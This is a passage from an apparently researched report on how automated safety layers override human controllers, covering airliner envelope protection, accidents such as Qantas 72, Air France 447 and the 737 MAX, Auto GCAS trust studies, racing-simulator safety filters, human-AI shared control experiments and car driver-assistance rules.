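Disagreement between sensors can also disconnect the autopilot, even when the aircraft is flying normally. This often happens when the crew is already busy with failure messages. Airbus is trying to make such handovers rarer. Its A350 was the first Airbus with an autopilot that could compensate for certain sensor and system failures and stay engaged. Since 2020, Airbus has been upgrading A320s and A330s to do the same.

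Niedermeier and Lambregts propose building automatic and manual flight on the same core controller, which would hold a flight path. The pilot would move the stick to change the path, and the controller would hold the new path when the pilot let go. They suggest this because pilots now have to keep several mental models of the aircraft and switch between them under stress. The design would treat pilot and autopilot more alike, but it concerns how the aircraft responds, and they don't say that both should have the same outer limits.

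### Hard limits and soft limits

In normal law, an Airbus has hard limits, which the pilot can't exceed. The Boeing 777 has soft limits, which resist the pilot but can be overridden with deliberate effort. Near a stall, the column becomes much heavier to pull and warnings sound, but a pilot who keeps pulling can stall the aircraft. At steep bank angles, the control wheel pushes back. A guarded switch on the 777's overhead panel turns off the main flight computers and connects the pilot's controls more directly to the control surfaces. Airbus provides no single switch that does this.

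The disagreement between the two companies was partly about hardware. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) describes unpublished research by Boeing and the test company Calspan, which suggested that rising resistance works poorly on a small sidestick. Airbus may therefore have had little choice once it chose a sidestick. Rogers, an A320 captain, wrote the report for a committee of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union with an interest in pilot authority, but the report is fair to Airbus and includes some test results that don't support his argument.

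The dispute centres on the load limit of 2.5 g. Regulations require the structure to withstand 50% more than this, or about 3.8 g, before it fails. If an intact aircraft is diving towards the ground and can't pull up in time at 2.5 g, Rogers would rather let the pilot exceed the limit and risk bending the aircraft than guarantee a crash.

His argument is strong for a fast dive. At constant speed, the height an aircraft loses while levelling out is roughly proportional to 1/(n − 1), where n is the load factor. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 360 metres in a 2.5 g pull-out and about 220 metres at 3.5 g.

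Rogers also argues that the limit is too cautious when an aircraft is lightly loaded. An A320 weighing 169,750 pounds must survive a load of about 637,000 pounds, or 3.8 g. Once it has burned enough fuel to weigh 130,000 pounds, it would reach that load only at 4.9 g. But an Airbus engineering executive told him that no analysis supported flying at 4.9 g. The engines, for instance, don't get lighter during the flight, so their mountings would carry more load than at 3.8 g.

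At low speed the argument for extra g mostly doesn't apply. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft flying at 1.3 times its stalling speed, which is typical of an approach to land, will stall at about 1.7 g, before it can reach the 2.5 g limit. The pilot needs to reach the best angle of attack quickly and hold it, and pulling harder makes the climb worse. Investigators of a 1995 Boeing 757 crash near Cali, Colombia, concluded that with perfect control of this angle, the aircraft could have been climbing 300 feet above the point where it hit the mountain.

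Rogers's committee tested terrain escapes in an A330 at Toulouse and a 777 in Seattle. Neither type had a clear advantage when pilots flew a fixed set of inputs. When pilots aimed for a target, they reached it faster and more consistently in the A330, because they could pull the stick fully back and leave the rest to the computers. The 777 could reach higher pitch rates and more g, which got it back to its starting height sooner but didn't necessarily reduce the height it lost. The committee also found that no US operator of fly-by-wire Airbuses was following the recommended procedure of pulling the stick fully back and relying on the hard limits, because none thought it prudent.

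Despite these results, the evaluation team preferred soft limits. They called this a subjective judgement, based on the possibility of situations the designers hadn't foreseen. Rogers gave the example of an A320 that landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993 and began to aquaplane. Its logic allowed reverse thrust and other braking devices only when there was enough weight on both main wheels, and for several seconds there wasn't. The pilots couldn't override it, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

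Lauber conceded to Evans that designers had probably missed some circumstances, but he mainly argued that a good protection keeps the aircraft out of situations that need more than 2.5 g. He saw the China Airlines dive as one such preventable situation, while pilots like Rogers took it as proof that crews sometimes need 5 g. Lauber added that an airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career. Rogers had suggested a button that would release another half a g with each press. Lauber thought this could take a pilot from the edge of a stall into a full one, and said there was no data to base training on.

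For terrain escapes at approach speed, the tests favour the Airbus design. Rogers has the better argument for high-speed dives, though these should be rarer in an aircraft with working protections. His committee recommended combining hard limits that pilots can reach easily with an emergency override. In theory, this is better than either company's design, provided that pilots use the override only when they should. The general case for a right to override depends on the same condition.

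### What accident data can show

Fly-by-wire aircraft with envelope protection have a good safety record. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, which killed 848 people. None involved a fly-by-wire aircraft. Airbus reports that accidents involving loss of control in flight have fallen by 89% for the latest generation of airliners.

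Neither figure can show whether hard or soft limits are safer. The A320 and the 777 are both in the fly-by-wire group, so the stall count is zero for both designs. The 89% figure compares newer aircraft with older ones, which also differ in their displays, engines, warning systems and training. By 2012 Airbus had delivered about 6,300 fly-by-wire airliners and Boeing about 1,000. Many of the Airbuses flew short routes with several landings a day, while the 777 mostly flew long ones. There were also so few accidents that a real difference between the designs would be hard to detect.

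Accident counts also leave out most cases where a protection worked. In July 2012 the crew of an Air France A321 approaching Paris failed to notice that they were losing speed, and the angle-of-attack protection activated. Nobody was hurt, and the event is known because the BEA, the French investigation agency, published *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed* (2014). Failures are easier to find, and several happened because the protection had the wrong data or none.

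### Qantas 72: a stall that wasn't happening

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet towards Perth with 315 people on board when one of the A330's three units supplying airspeed, altitude and angle of attack began sending false values marked as valid. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. The captain noticed that his display was fluctuating while the first officer's and the standby instruments were steady, so he stopped using it. The flight computers kept using the faulty unit, and two minutes after the fault began they pushed the nose down.

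The ATSB traced this to a gap in how the computers checked angle of attack. They normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2. If either moved too far from the middle of the three readings, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the bad reading persisted for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. Otherwise, after the 1.2 seconds, they took one new sample without comparing it with the other sensors.

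A single short spike did no harm. But on Qantas 72, a second spike was present when the computers took the unchecked sample. Sensor 1 gave 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 gave 2.3, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees. If this value had exceeded 30 degrees, another check would have switched the aircraft to alternate law, which lacks the angle-of-attack protection.

The angle-of-attack protection then contributed 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, and a function that counters pitching up at high speed added another 6. The captain pulled back immediately, but for about 1.8 seconds his stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. Almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The computers pushed the nose down again less than three minutes later, though not as far.

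The autopilot stopped using the bad data sooner than the protection did, partly because the two have different fallbacks. A pilot takes over when an autopilot disconnects, but a stall protection that shuts down stays off for the rest of the flight, so designers have reason to make it tolerate brief faults. The captain was also able to compare whole displays and doubt one of them, even though the cockpit had no angle-of-attack display and no message warned him of a problem with the flight controls.

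The ATSB found only this one case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That is about 3.6 per 100 million flight hours, within the rate that certification rules allowed for a failure of this severity. Airbus had also limited the consequences near the ground. Below 500 feet, the angle-of-attack protection acted only after two seconds of high readings, and the computers would have rejected a faulty unit after one second. Airbus redesigned the algorithm after the accident.

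Soft limits might not have prevented an upset like this, because false data can enter the ordinary control law as well as the protections. In 2005 a 777 climbing out of Perth pitched up to nearly 20 degrees after an accelerometer failed and a software error put one that had failed earlier back into use.

The ATSB considered whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had disturbed a chip in the Qantas unit, but didn't have enough evidence to decide. The question arose again in October 2025, when a JetBlue A320 briefly pitched down without a command while the autopilot was engaged. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer, and airlines had to change the software or hardware on thousands of A320-family aircraft. A fault in that computer occurs downstream of both the pilot and the autopilot, so neither can prevent it from moving the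 aircraft.

### Two frozen sensors that outvoted a good one

With three sensors, computers can usually identify a faulty one because the other two agree. If two fail in the same way, the computers reject the one that works. The ATSB notes that Airbus knew of this possibility when it developed the A330 and classed a simultaneous failure of two units as extremely improbable, meaning a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour.

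Such estimates depend on failures being independent. If each sensor had a one in 100,000 chance of jamming in a given hour, the chance of two jamming independently in that hour would be one in ten billion. But the sensors are vanes on the outside of the same aircraft, flying through the same weather, so water can freeze in more than one of them.

This happened to Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 carrying 109 passengers from Bilbao to Munich on 5 November 2014. The Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* gives the sequence from the flight recorder. Eight minutes after departure, the first sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees, and a minute later the second stuck at 4.6. Both readings were normal for a climb, so nothing happened at first. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so the computers lower the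 protection threshold. As the A321 climbed and accelerated, the threshold fell to the stuck readings.

Shortly before the aircraft reached 31,000 feet, the co-pilot noticed something odd on the airspeed scale and disconnected the autopilot, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators. The aircraft began to descend and lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. They then had to keep pulling on the stick to stay level.

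The pilots had no switch to turn off the protection, so they exchanged messages with maintenance engineers on the ground. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* reports that they first switched off the third data unit, without effect. The engineers saw from the data that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen and suggested switching off unit 2. When the pilots did so, the aircraft dropped into alternate law and the nose-down command stopped. The pilots had stopped a false intervention by deliberately removing some of the data that the safety layer needed. They flew for about another hour and landed safely.

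In December 2012 EASA, the European aviation regulator, had already issued an emergency procedure for blocked sensors on some A320-family aircraft. If the nose dropped and a fully pulled stick couldn't stop it, the crew were to turn off two of the three units. After the Lufthansa incident, the US Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* required an emergency procedure in the manuals of the whole A320 family, and a later directive from the department required airlines to replace certain sensors. The procedure works as an off switch, but it is hard to find in a diving aircraft if the crew haven't learned it. Rogers had complained 15 years earlier that there was no simple off switch.

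The same fault can also stop the protection from working when the aircraft needs it. On 27 November 2008, a crew flying an A320 near Perpignan in France wanted to check its low-speed protection before returning the aircraft to its owner. Two of the three vanes had frozen, and the computers had rejected the good one. The pilots let the speed fall and waited for the protection, but it never activated. Meanwhile, the automatic trim moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface that carries the elevators, to its nose-up stop.

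The aircraft stalled, and the computers switched to a control law with no automatic trim. The pilot applied take-off thrust and pushed the stick fully forward. With the stabiliser in that position and the engines at high power, the elevators were too weak to lower the nose, which rose to 58 degrees. Neither pilot used the manual trim before the aircraft hit the sea. The investigators thought the pilots' habit of relying on automatic trim had made it hard for them to return to trimming by hand.

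### Air France 447: protection withdrawn

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an A330, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed probes. The computers detected the bad data, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft went into alternate law without angle-of-attack protection.

As Niedermeier and Lambregts describe it, the co-pilot commanded nose-up for long periods. The aircraft climbed and slowed, and the crew didn't respond to the stall warning. When the aircraft stalled, the co-pilot kept pulling, and the automatic trim moved the stabiliser to its nose-up stop, where it stayed until the aircraft hit the sea. In normal law, with good data, the protection would have limited the angle of attack even with the same stick movements.

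The control law, C*, may have made recovery harder. It adds up the difference between the commanded manoeuvre and the measured one, and moves the elevator to reduce it. A stalled wing can't produce the commanded lift, so the difference keeps growing and drives the elevator further nose-up. The trim then follows the elevator. A pilot who pushes forward late may first have to overcome all the nose-up elevator and trim that has built up. Niedermeier and Lambregts recommend stopping automatic nose-up trim well before a stall, so that the elevators always have enough power to recover.

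Withdrawing the protection seems reasonable on its own, since Qantas 72 had shown the harm a protection can do when it acts on false data. But the autopilot and the protection disappeared together, which left the pilots with unfamiliar handling and confusing warnings in an aircraft they could now stall. Better information is one remedy, and since 2021 Airbus has offered a backup that estimates airspeed from the angle of attack, the aircraft's weight and the load factor. This works because the lift on a wing at a given angle depends on speed. The backup doesn't need the probes that froze on Air France 447, but it wouldn't have helped Lufthansa 1829, where the angle-of-attack sensors failed.

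### MCAS: a function for human hands

Boeing's 737 MAX has conventional controls, with cables running from the column to the tail. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward and higher. At high angles of attack with the flaps retracted, they made the nose too easy to raise. Certification rules require the force needed to pull the column back to increase progressively as the aircraft approaches a stall. To meet this requirement, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which turned the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down.

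MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. Boeing limited it to manual flight because it was meant to make the column feel right to a human pilot, which doesn't matter when the autopilot is flying. The same angle-of-attack reading would therefore move the stabiliser under a human pilot but not under the autopilot.

The original version of MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor feeding it on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157. That crew had managed to engage the autopilot for about half a minute despite the faulty sensor, and MCAS first pushed the nose down within seconds of the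 autopilot disconnecting.

A faulty sensor was so dangerous because MCAS could move the stabiliser a long way, and do so repeatedly. One activation could turn it by up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilot reversed this with the trim switch, MCAS could activate again five seconds later. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from trimming nose-down. Boeing had to disable this safeguard for MCAS, because MCAS was meant to act while the pilot was pulling.

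Pilots could still cut power to the stabiliser motor with two switches, and a different crew had done so on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. But Lion Air's pilot manuals hadn't described MCAS. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but then found the manual trim wheel too hard to turn at their speed. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The US Federal Aviation Administration allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS still acts only in manual flight, but it now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract with the column alone. The original MCAS could do so after several activations, whereas Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft had always let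 the pilot overpower a limit.

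## How do people respond when a safety layer overrides them?

How people react to an override affects how much protection a safety layer gives, because people who distrust the layer may fight it or switch it off. The pilots who struggled with MCAS had only minutes to work out why their aircraft kept lowering its nose. By then, researchers had been studying milder automation surprises for more than twenty years.

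### Automation surprise on the A320

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University described pilots' experiences with the flight management system, a computer that guides an aircraft along a programmed route. They also described an experiment on how well pilots understood the system and kept track of what it was doing.

The early studies covered aircraft with broadly similar automation, so Sarter and Woods (2000) turned to the A320 in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*. They gathered accounts from pilots who flew it, then had pilots fly a full mission in a simulator. They found that the newer automation still surprised pilots, who still made mistakes about its mode. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to step in too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods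 thought this might be because the A320's systems acted more independently and affected one another more.

A mode is a setting that determines what the automation does with an instruction. Suppose a pilot dials in 3.3, meaning a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot is in a mode that treats the entry as 3,300 feet per minute. At 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft descends four times as fast as the pilot intended.

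Mismatches like this can start when the automation changes mode without a request from the pilot, for example on reaching a selected altitude. The only sign may be a few new letters on a display, which a busy pilot can miss. The pilot then predicts the aircraft's behaviour from the wrong mode, and may not notice the error until the aircraft does something odd, because several modes can look alike in steady flight. Sarter and Woods describe this lack of mode awareness as a breakdown in coordination between people and machines, not as the pilot's failure alone.

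Most of the automation in these studies was designed to fly a route, not to block dangerous commands. But a safety layer's intervention is also a change the pilot didn't request, and automation that cancels a pilot's action is a common cause of surprise. Some surprise may be unavoidable, because a layer that works well acts mainly when the controller has missed a danger. A pilot who had noticed a mountain ahead would usually have turned away already.

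*Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017) reported on a survey of a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots. The average pilot had about three automation surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences. Fewer than 10% of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. If those cases were typical, the average pilot would experience at most about one such state every three years. The survey could only count surprises that pilots noticed and remembered, so it would have missed a mode change that nobody spotted.

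Researchers disagree about how to explain these events. In one model, the individual pilot is surprised because he or she failed to monitor or understand the automation. In the other, people make sense of a situation using knowledge spread across the crew and the equipment, and they are surprised when events stop fitting their explanation. *Models of Automation Surprise* compared the two using a field survey and found a good fit for the second. This supports Sarter and Woods's view and suggests that making the automation's behaviour easier to follow will help more than telling pilots to pay more attention.

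### One estimate of danger, two kinds of correction

Oh and colleagues, at Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, used a racing simulator to test directly what happens when automation intervenes in different ways, which surveys of working pilots can't show. They compared two filters that measured danger in the same way and differed only in how they responded to it.

A neural network produced that measure from the car's speed, position and recent commands, the shape of the track ahead and the nearest opponent. For each situation x and command u, it estimated Q(x, u), the smallest distance the car will have from the edge of the track or the opponent's car if the driver sends u now and the best possible driving follows. V(x) is the value of Q for the best available command. While V(x) is positive, the car is in the safe set.

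The abrupt filter passed every command as long as V(x) was above zero. At zero it ignored the driver and applied a fallback, which came from a second neural network trained to keep the margin as large as possible. The gradual filter sent the command closest to the driver's that satisfied

Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7 × V(x)

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 m/s towards a bend, and V(x) is 5 metres. The filters check commands thirty times a second. Holding speed until the next check would use about 2 metres of margin and leave Q at 3. The abrupt filter would allow that, but the gradual filter would require Q to be at least 3.5, so it would add some braking.

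The gradual filter could in principle choose any combination of steering, throttle and brake, but letting it do so gave unsatisfactory safety results because the network's estimates contained errors. Oh and colleagues therefore restricted the choice to points on a line between the driver's command and the fallback's. This is close to the blending that Singletary and colleagues used on their racing drone, except that here the safety rule sets the weight given to each command. Because of the errors, neither filter came with a proof of safety, so Oh and colleagues relied on measured results.

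The team recruited 83 unpaid volunteers, mainly at its own university. The typical participant could drive but had never raced. Twenty-nine people got the gradual filter, 29 the abrupt one and 25 no filter. Average skill was similar in each group. Participants drove a powerful BMW around the Silverstone circuit against a slower Mazda, which encouraged them to overtake.

Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with their group's assigned assistance, if any, then another five minutes without help. Before the middle session, participants heard only that they might get AI assistance, so people in the unassisted group could think they were getting some. Whenever the abrupt or gradual filter acted, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of the correction, so drivers with either filter got the same kind of information.

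The gradual filter intervened 30.3% of the time and the abrupt filter 19.7%. Oh and colleagues measured the size of the changes as the distance between the driver's command and the one the car received, with steering, throttle and brake on scales from −1 to 1. The average distance was 0.184 with the gradual filter and 0.305 with the abrupt one. If these averages include the time when the filter wasn't acting, as the published distributions do, the average correction was about 0.6 with the gradual filter and 1.5 with the abrupt one.

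Drivers felt more in control with the filter that intervened more often. The table compares the gradual filter with each alternative in the middle session.

| Measure | Gradual filter against no filter | Gradual filter against abrupt filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| All failures | Fewer | No significant difference |
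| Confidence in driving safely | Higher | No significant difference |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Higher |
| Smoothness, felt and measured | No significant difference | Better |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |
| Lap time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Drivers with the abrupt filter reported less sense of control and less smoothness in the second session than in the first. Unassisted drivers, whose cars did exactly what they told them to, gave the highest average scores for both. The gap between them and the gradual group was not statistically significant, and Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter doesn't compromise the driver's sense of control. That conclusion is a little strong, because with 25 to 29 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss a modest loss of control. For the same reason, it doesn't establish that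 the two filters are equally safe, although the gradual one had fewer failures on average.

Collisions are a special case. The team had trained the network to treat the opponent as part of the surroundings. If they had trained it for an opponent trying to cause a crash, the filter would have made overtaking impossible. Many participants also tried to overtake where real racing drivers wouldn't and ran off the track before they could hit anyone, which may have reduced collisions among unassisted drivers.

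Only the gradual group had an average lap time under three minutes in the middle session. In the last session, when the filters were off again, both filter groups were slightly slower than the unassisted group, but neither difference was significant.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about automation surprise, although the filter was designed partly to reduce it. Participants rated predictability by responding to one positive and one negative statement, and their two answers were barely consistent. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this consistency, was 0.175, when the normal minimum is 0.7. Participants rated the abrupt filter as significantly less predictable than no filter, but the scale is too unreliable for that result to mean much. The scales for control, smoothness and satisfaction all passed the 0.7 threshold.

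The gradual filter started earlier, made smaller corrections and took account of what the driver was trying to do, and it is also unclear which of these the drivers liked. The abrupt filter's fallback was a neural network that nobody had trained to drive smoothly, so a late takeover by a smoother fallback might have bothered people less. The participants also felt no acceleration and knew that a crash would only put the car back on the track. In a real car, people might be more grateful for a rough correction, or more frightened by it.

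The experiment shows that two safety filters can use the same estimate of danger and correct the controller in very different ways. But the filters started acting on that estimate at different times. A designer who wants the same safety test for every controller therefore has to decide whether the filters must use the same estimate or intervene at the same moment.

The number 0.7 helps to set that moment, and in theory changing it doesn't affect safety. Oh and colleagues chose it after trying the filter themselves. They then let a learned racing policy drive in place of people for ten minutes at each of ten settings from 0 to 0.9. Higher settings made the ride smoother but changed the policy's commands more. When the team gave equal weight to two measures of smoothness and one of how much the commands changed, 0.7 was a good compromise. Smoothness might matter much less for a learned policy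 driving an empty car, and a designer could choose a lower setting without retraining the network.

### Why fighter pilots accepted a late takeover

Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter jets away from the ground, is more like the abrupt filter. It intervenes only at almost the last moment, and then takes over completely. The test pilots who flew it came to trust it, largely because it intervened so late, even though the racing results suggest that pilots would resent this kind of takeover.

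The two settings differ in how often the layer acts. The abrupt filter took over for about a fifth of the session, often from people who were still learning the track. A fighter pilot could fly for years without triggering Auto GCAS. Fighter pilots also fly close to the ground on purpose, so an early correction, even a gentle one, could spoil an attack.

Auto GCAS took thirty years to develop. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) traces it to a test F-16 in 1984. The first version used a radar altimeter to find the ground, and a digital terrain map replaced the altimeter in the early 1990s. US funding ran out in 1996, and the team looked for partners abroad. Sweden joined for two test programmes. The project became a priority only after May 2003, when the US Secretary of Defense told the armed services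 to halve their accidents. An analysis for the Pentagon then found that numerous ground-warning systems had not changed the rate of crashes into the ground, and that fighters could meet the target only with Auto GCAS.

Niedober and colleagues give several reasons why warnings weren't enough. False alarms led pilots to turn the warnings off. An unconscious or disoriented pilot couldn't respond to a warning, and even an alert pilot might misread it or fly the wrong escape. An automatic pull-up avoids the problems of incapacitation and pilot error, but it makes false alarms worse because they now take control of the aircraft away from the pilot.

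The team therefore measured danger in seconds. Earlier systems used height above the ground, but 500 feet is plenty in level flight and far too little in a steep dive. In the flight tests used to set the 1.5-second criterion, pilots also rated their anxiety each time they pulled up, which showed whether they had reacted sooner or later than they meant to. The tests suggested that pilots accept a recovery if it starts late and uses much of the aircraft's manoeuvring ability. Niedober and colleagues found that the same time limit should work for any aircraft, because the calculation of the strongest available pull-up already accounts for differences between types.

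The 1.5 seconds also determined how accurate the equipment had to be. Auto GCAS has to start the pull-up early enough to allow for errors in its terrain map, its sensors and its model of the maneuver. Together, those allowances had to fit within the 1.5 seconds, or the system would have intervened before pilots thought it necessary.

Some resistance to Auto GCAS had nothing to do with its engineering. In controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, report hearing of a belief within the Air Force that "CFIT weeds out the weak", meaning that good pilots don't crash and so don't need the system. Combat equipment also tended to get funding before safety equipment, so supporters presented Auto GCAS as both. Rumours spread that the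 system didn't work, although none of the crashed aircraft had carried it. Some pilots were sure they had flown with Auto GCAS when they had used a different system.

Koltai and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had all flown with Auto GCAS. Eleven of them drew a graph of their trust in the system against how capable they thought it was. Their trust tended to start below the level that capability warranted and end only slightly below it. The pilots described this remaining suspicion as part of their training. Many also thought Auto GCAS would be good for their colleagues but didn't mention needing it themselves, even though nearly all of them knew someone who had died in the kind of crash it is designed to prevent.

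Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, drew on the same interviews and concluded that pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Pilots also valued its reliability in tests and the familiar pull-up manoeuvre. They said Auto GCAS didn't act sooner than they would have themselves. This is the pilots' impression, and neither study gives a measured rate of false pull-ups.

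The pilots also used a ten-point scale to rate how much automation they would accept. At level 1 the computer only carries out what a person has decided, while at level 10 it decides everything, including whether to tell anyone. Koltai and colleagues report that 64% of the pilots would be comfortable with level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and must then tell the person what it did. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers, and 80% chose the same level. The pilots with the least experience of Auto GCAS gave the lowest ratings. This is consistent with experience building trust, but pilots who liked the system may also have stayed with it longer.

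The pilots disagreed about how much warning to give. When Auto GCAS detects a possible collision, two arrowheads can appear at the sides of the pilot's display and move towards each other, meeting when the system starts the pull-up. This makes the takeover less surprising and gives the pilot a chance to act first. But pilots can also use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can fly before the system reacts, and some feared that others would do this. Pilots who test aircraft during development generally wanted the display off by default, while those who test them for operational use wanted it on. Koltai and colleagues propose settling the disagreement in a simulator by showing the arrowheads to only some pilots and comparing how low the two groups fly.

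The participants in these studies had helped to develop or test Auto GCAS, many of them liked and respected the engineers, and the interviews took place before the system had a record in service. Ordinary squadron pilots might have been harder to convince. Both teams acknowledge this weakness. The studies also had no comparison group, so they can't show that the late trigger caused the participants' trust.

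Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. Neither count is dated, so the current total may be higher. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades but gives no total.

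Counting a save means judging that the pilot wouldn't have pulled up in time. That is easy to accept for the student who blacked out in 2016, but less certain for a pilot who was merely distracted. Either way, the saves show that these pilots had left the system on. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and, instead of fighting the system, pulled harder himself.

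At NASA's request, a pilot saved by Auto GCAS later visited Edwards Air Force Base and met the squadron that had tested it. The U.S. Air Force reports that a pilot from that squadron died in 2001 when he flew into the ground in a jet without the system. The test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that they were more likely to trust a new technology when a fellow pilot presented it, so meetings like this one may build more trust than statistics do.

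### When a person and an AI share control

In the racing car and the F-16, the layer overrides one person. In more automated systems, the command it checks may come partly from a person and partly from software. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*. People in virtual-reality headsets used hand controllers to pick up three cubes among obstacles and put them in a basket. In some trials, software helped by blending the person's movement with its own planned grasp.

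Blending two safe movements can produce an unsafe one. If the person guides the arm to the left of a post and the software guides it to the right, the average of the two commands sends it into the post. Guler and colleagues therefore apply their safety filter to the combined command, after the blend. The filter is controller-agnostic because it has no information about how much of the command came from the person.

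Ten people each tried six set-ups, which combined three ways of handling obstacles (ignoring them, penalising getting close, or applying the filter's stricter rule) with or without the software's help. Some participants preferred the software's help with the filter, which had the highest average rating, while others preferred no help and no obstacle avoidance, which came second. None of the differences between pairs of set-ups was statistically significant, and Guler and colleagues present the ratings as trends.

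The software assistance may have contributed to collisions. Assistance without the strict filter tended to lead to more collisions than no assistance, and the filter reduced them. People who had the filter but no assistance had the fewest collisions. Guler and colleagues don't claim statistical significance for these comparisons either. Still, the split in preferences is a reason not to look only at average satisfaction, which can hide a group of people who would rather have no safety layer.

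In a Georgia Tech study, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 27 people identify ships from a simulated aircraft while an AI pilot flew it, supervised by a safety layer (*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence, Surveillance*, 2024). Flying over armed enemy ships would damage the aircraft. Participants could send the AI pilot waypoints, the places they wanted it to fly to. Only five had any flying experience.

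Each participant worked with four versions of the AI pilot, at two levels of workload. The simplest version accepted every waypoint, so the person had to keep the aircraft away from danger. Another used a control barrier function to steer around the armed ships. It suggested detours, and if the person didn't respond, it flew them, combining them with the person's waypoints.

Participants rated the version with the filter more highly. The aircraft returned with less damage but took longer, as expected with a filter that steers around hazards. *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews for intelligence, surveillance* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) adds that the teams' performance was more predictable with the filter. Participants thought well of the AI pilot when it succeeded and adjusted their trust when it failed.

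People were frustrated when an AI pilot changed their instructions without explanation. The filter wasn't necessarily the cause, since another version could refuse a waypoint instead of changing it. Under heavy workload, people were most aware of the situation with a version that suggested improvements to the search route and let them accept or reject each one. Asking for approval suits a search pattern, where a few seconds' delay does little harm, but it doesn't suit Auto GCAS, which may have to act while the pilot is unconscious.

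Most of these volunteers had never flown an aircraft, and nobody was in danger, so their ratings may not predict how a trained crew would react over a real enemy ship. But their complaint about unexplained changes resembles what Sarter and Woods found among airline pilots. Here the problem looks fairly easy to fix, because the filter already used the position and weapon range of every armed ship to calculate its detours. A display could have shown the person which ship the aircraft was avoiding.

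## How do cars and trains divide authority between the driver and the machine?

A new European car contains several safety layers, with different rules on whether the driver or the system has final control. Stability control can brake a single wheel whatever the driver is doing with the pedals, while a light push on the steering wheel overrides lane keeping. Regulators wrote these rules for human drivers, which caused problems when companies began replacing drivers with computers. Railways have found it much easier to use the same safety layer for human drivers and computers.

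### Who wins in five car systems

The table covers new cars in late 2026. Where European rules allow an off switch, the system turns back on the next time the car starts.

| System | What triggers it | How the driver can defeat it | Where it is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | The car turns more or less than the steering calls for | Off switch, on many cars | EU and US |
| Emergency braking | A collision is imminent | In the EU, a clear action such as flooring the accelerator, or an off switch | EU; US from September 2029, though the regulator has proposed a delay |
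| Lane keeping | The car drifts over a lane marking with no indicator on | Steering against it, or an off switch | EU |
| Speed assistance | The car exceeds the speed limit | Pressing the accelerator further, or an off switch | EU |
| Pedal-error control | The driver floors the accelerator from rest with an obstacle close ahead | Depends on the maker | Japan, from September 2028 |

Stability control compares how fast the car is rotating with how fast it should be rotating, given its speed and the angle of the steering wheel. It then brakes one wheel to correct the difference, which a driver couldn't do because the brake pedal works all four wheels at once. While the system is on, it overrides the driver in every conflict, but conflicts are rare because the correction takes the car where the driver is already steering.

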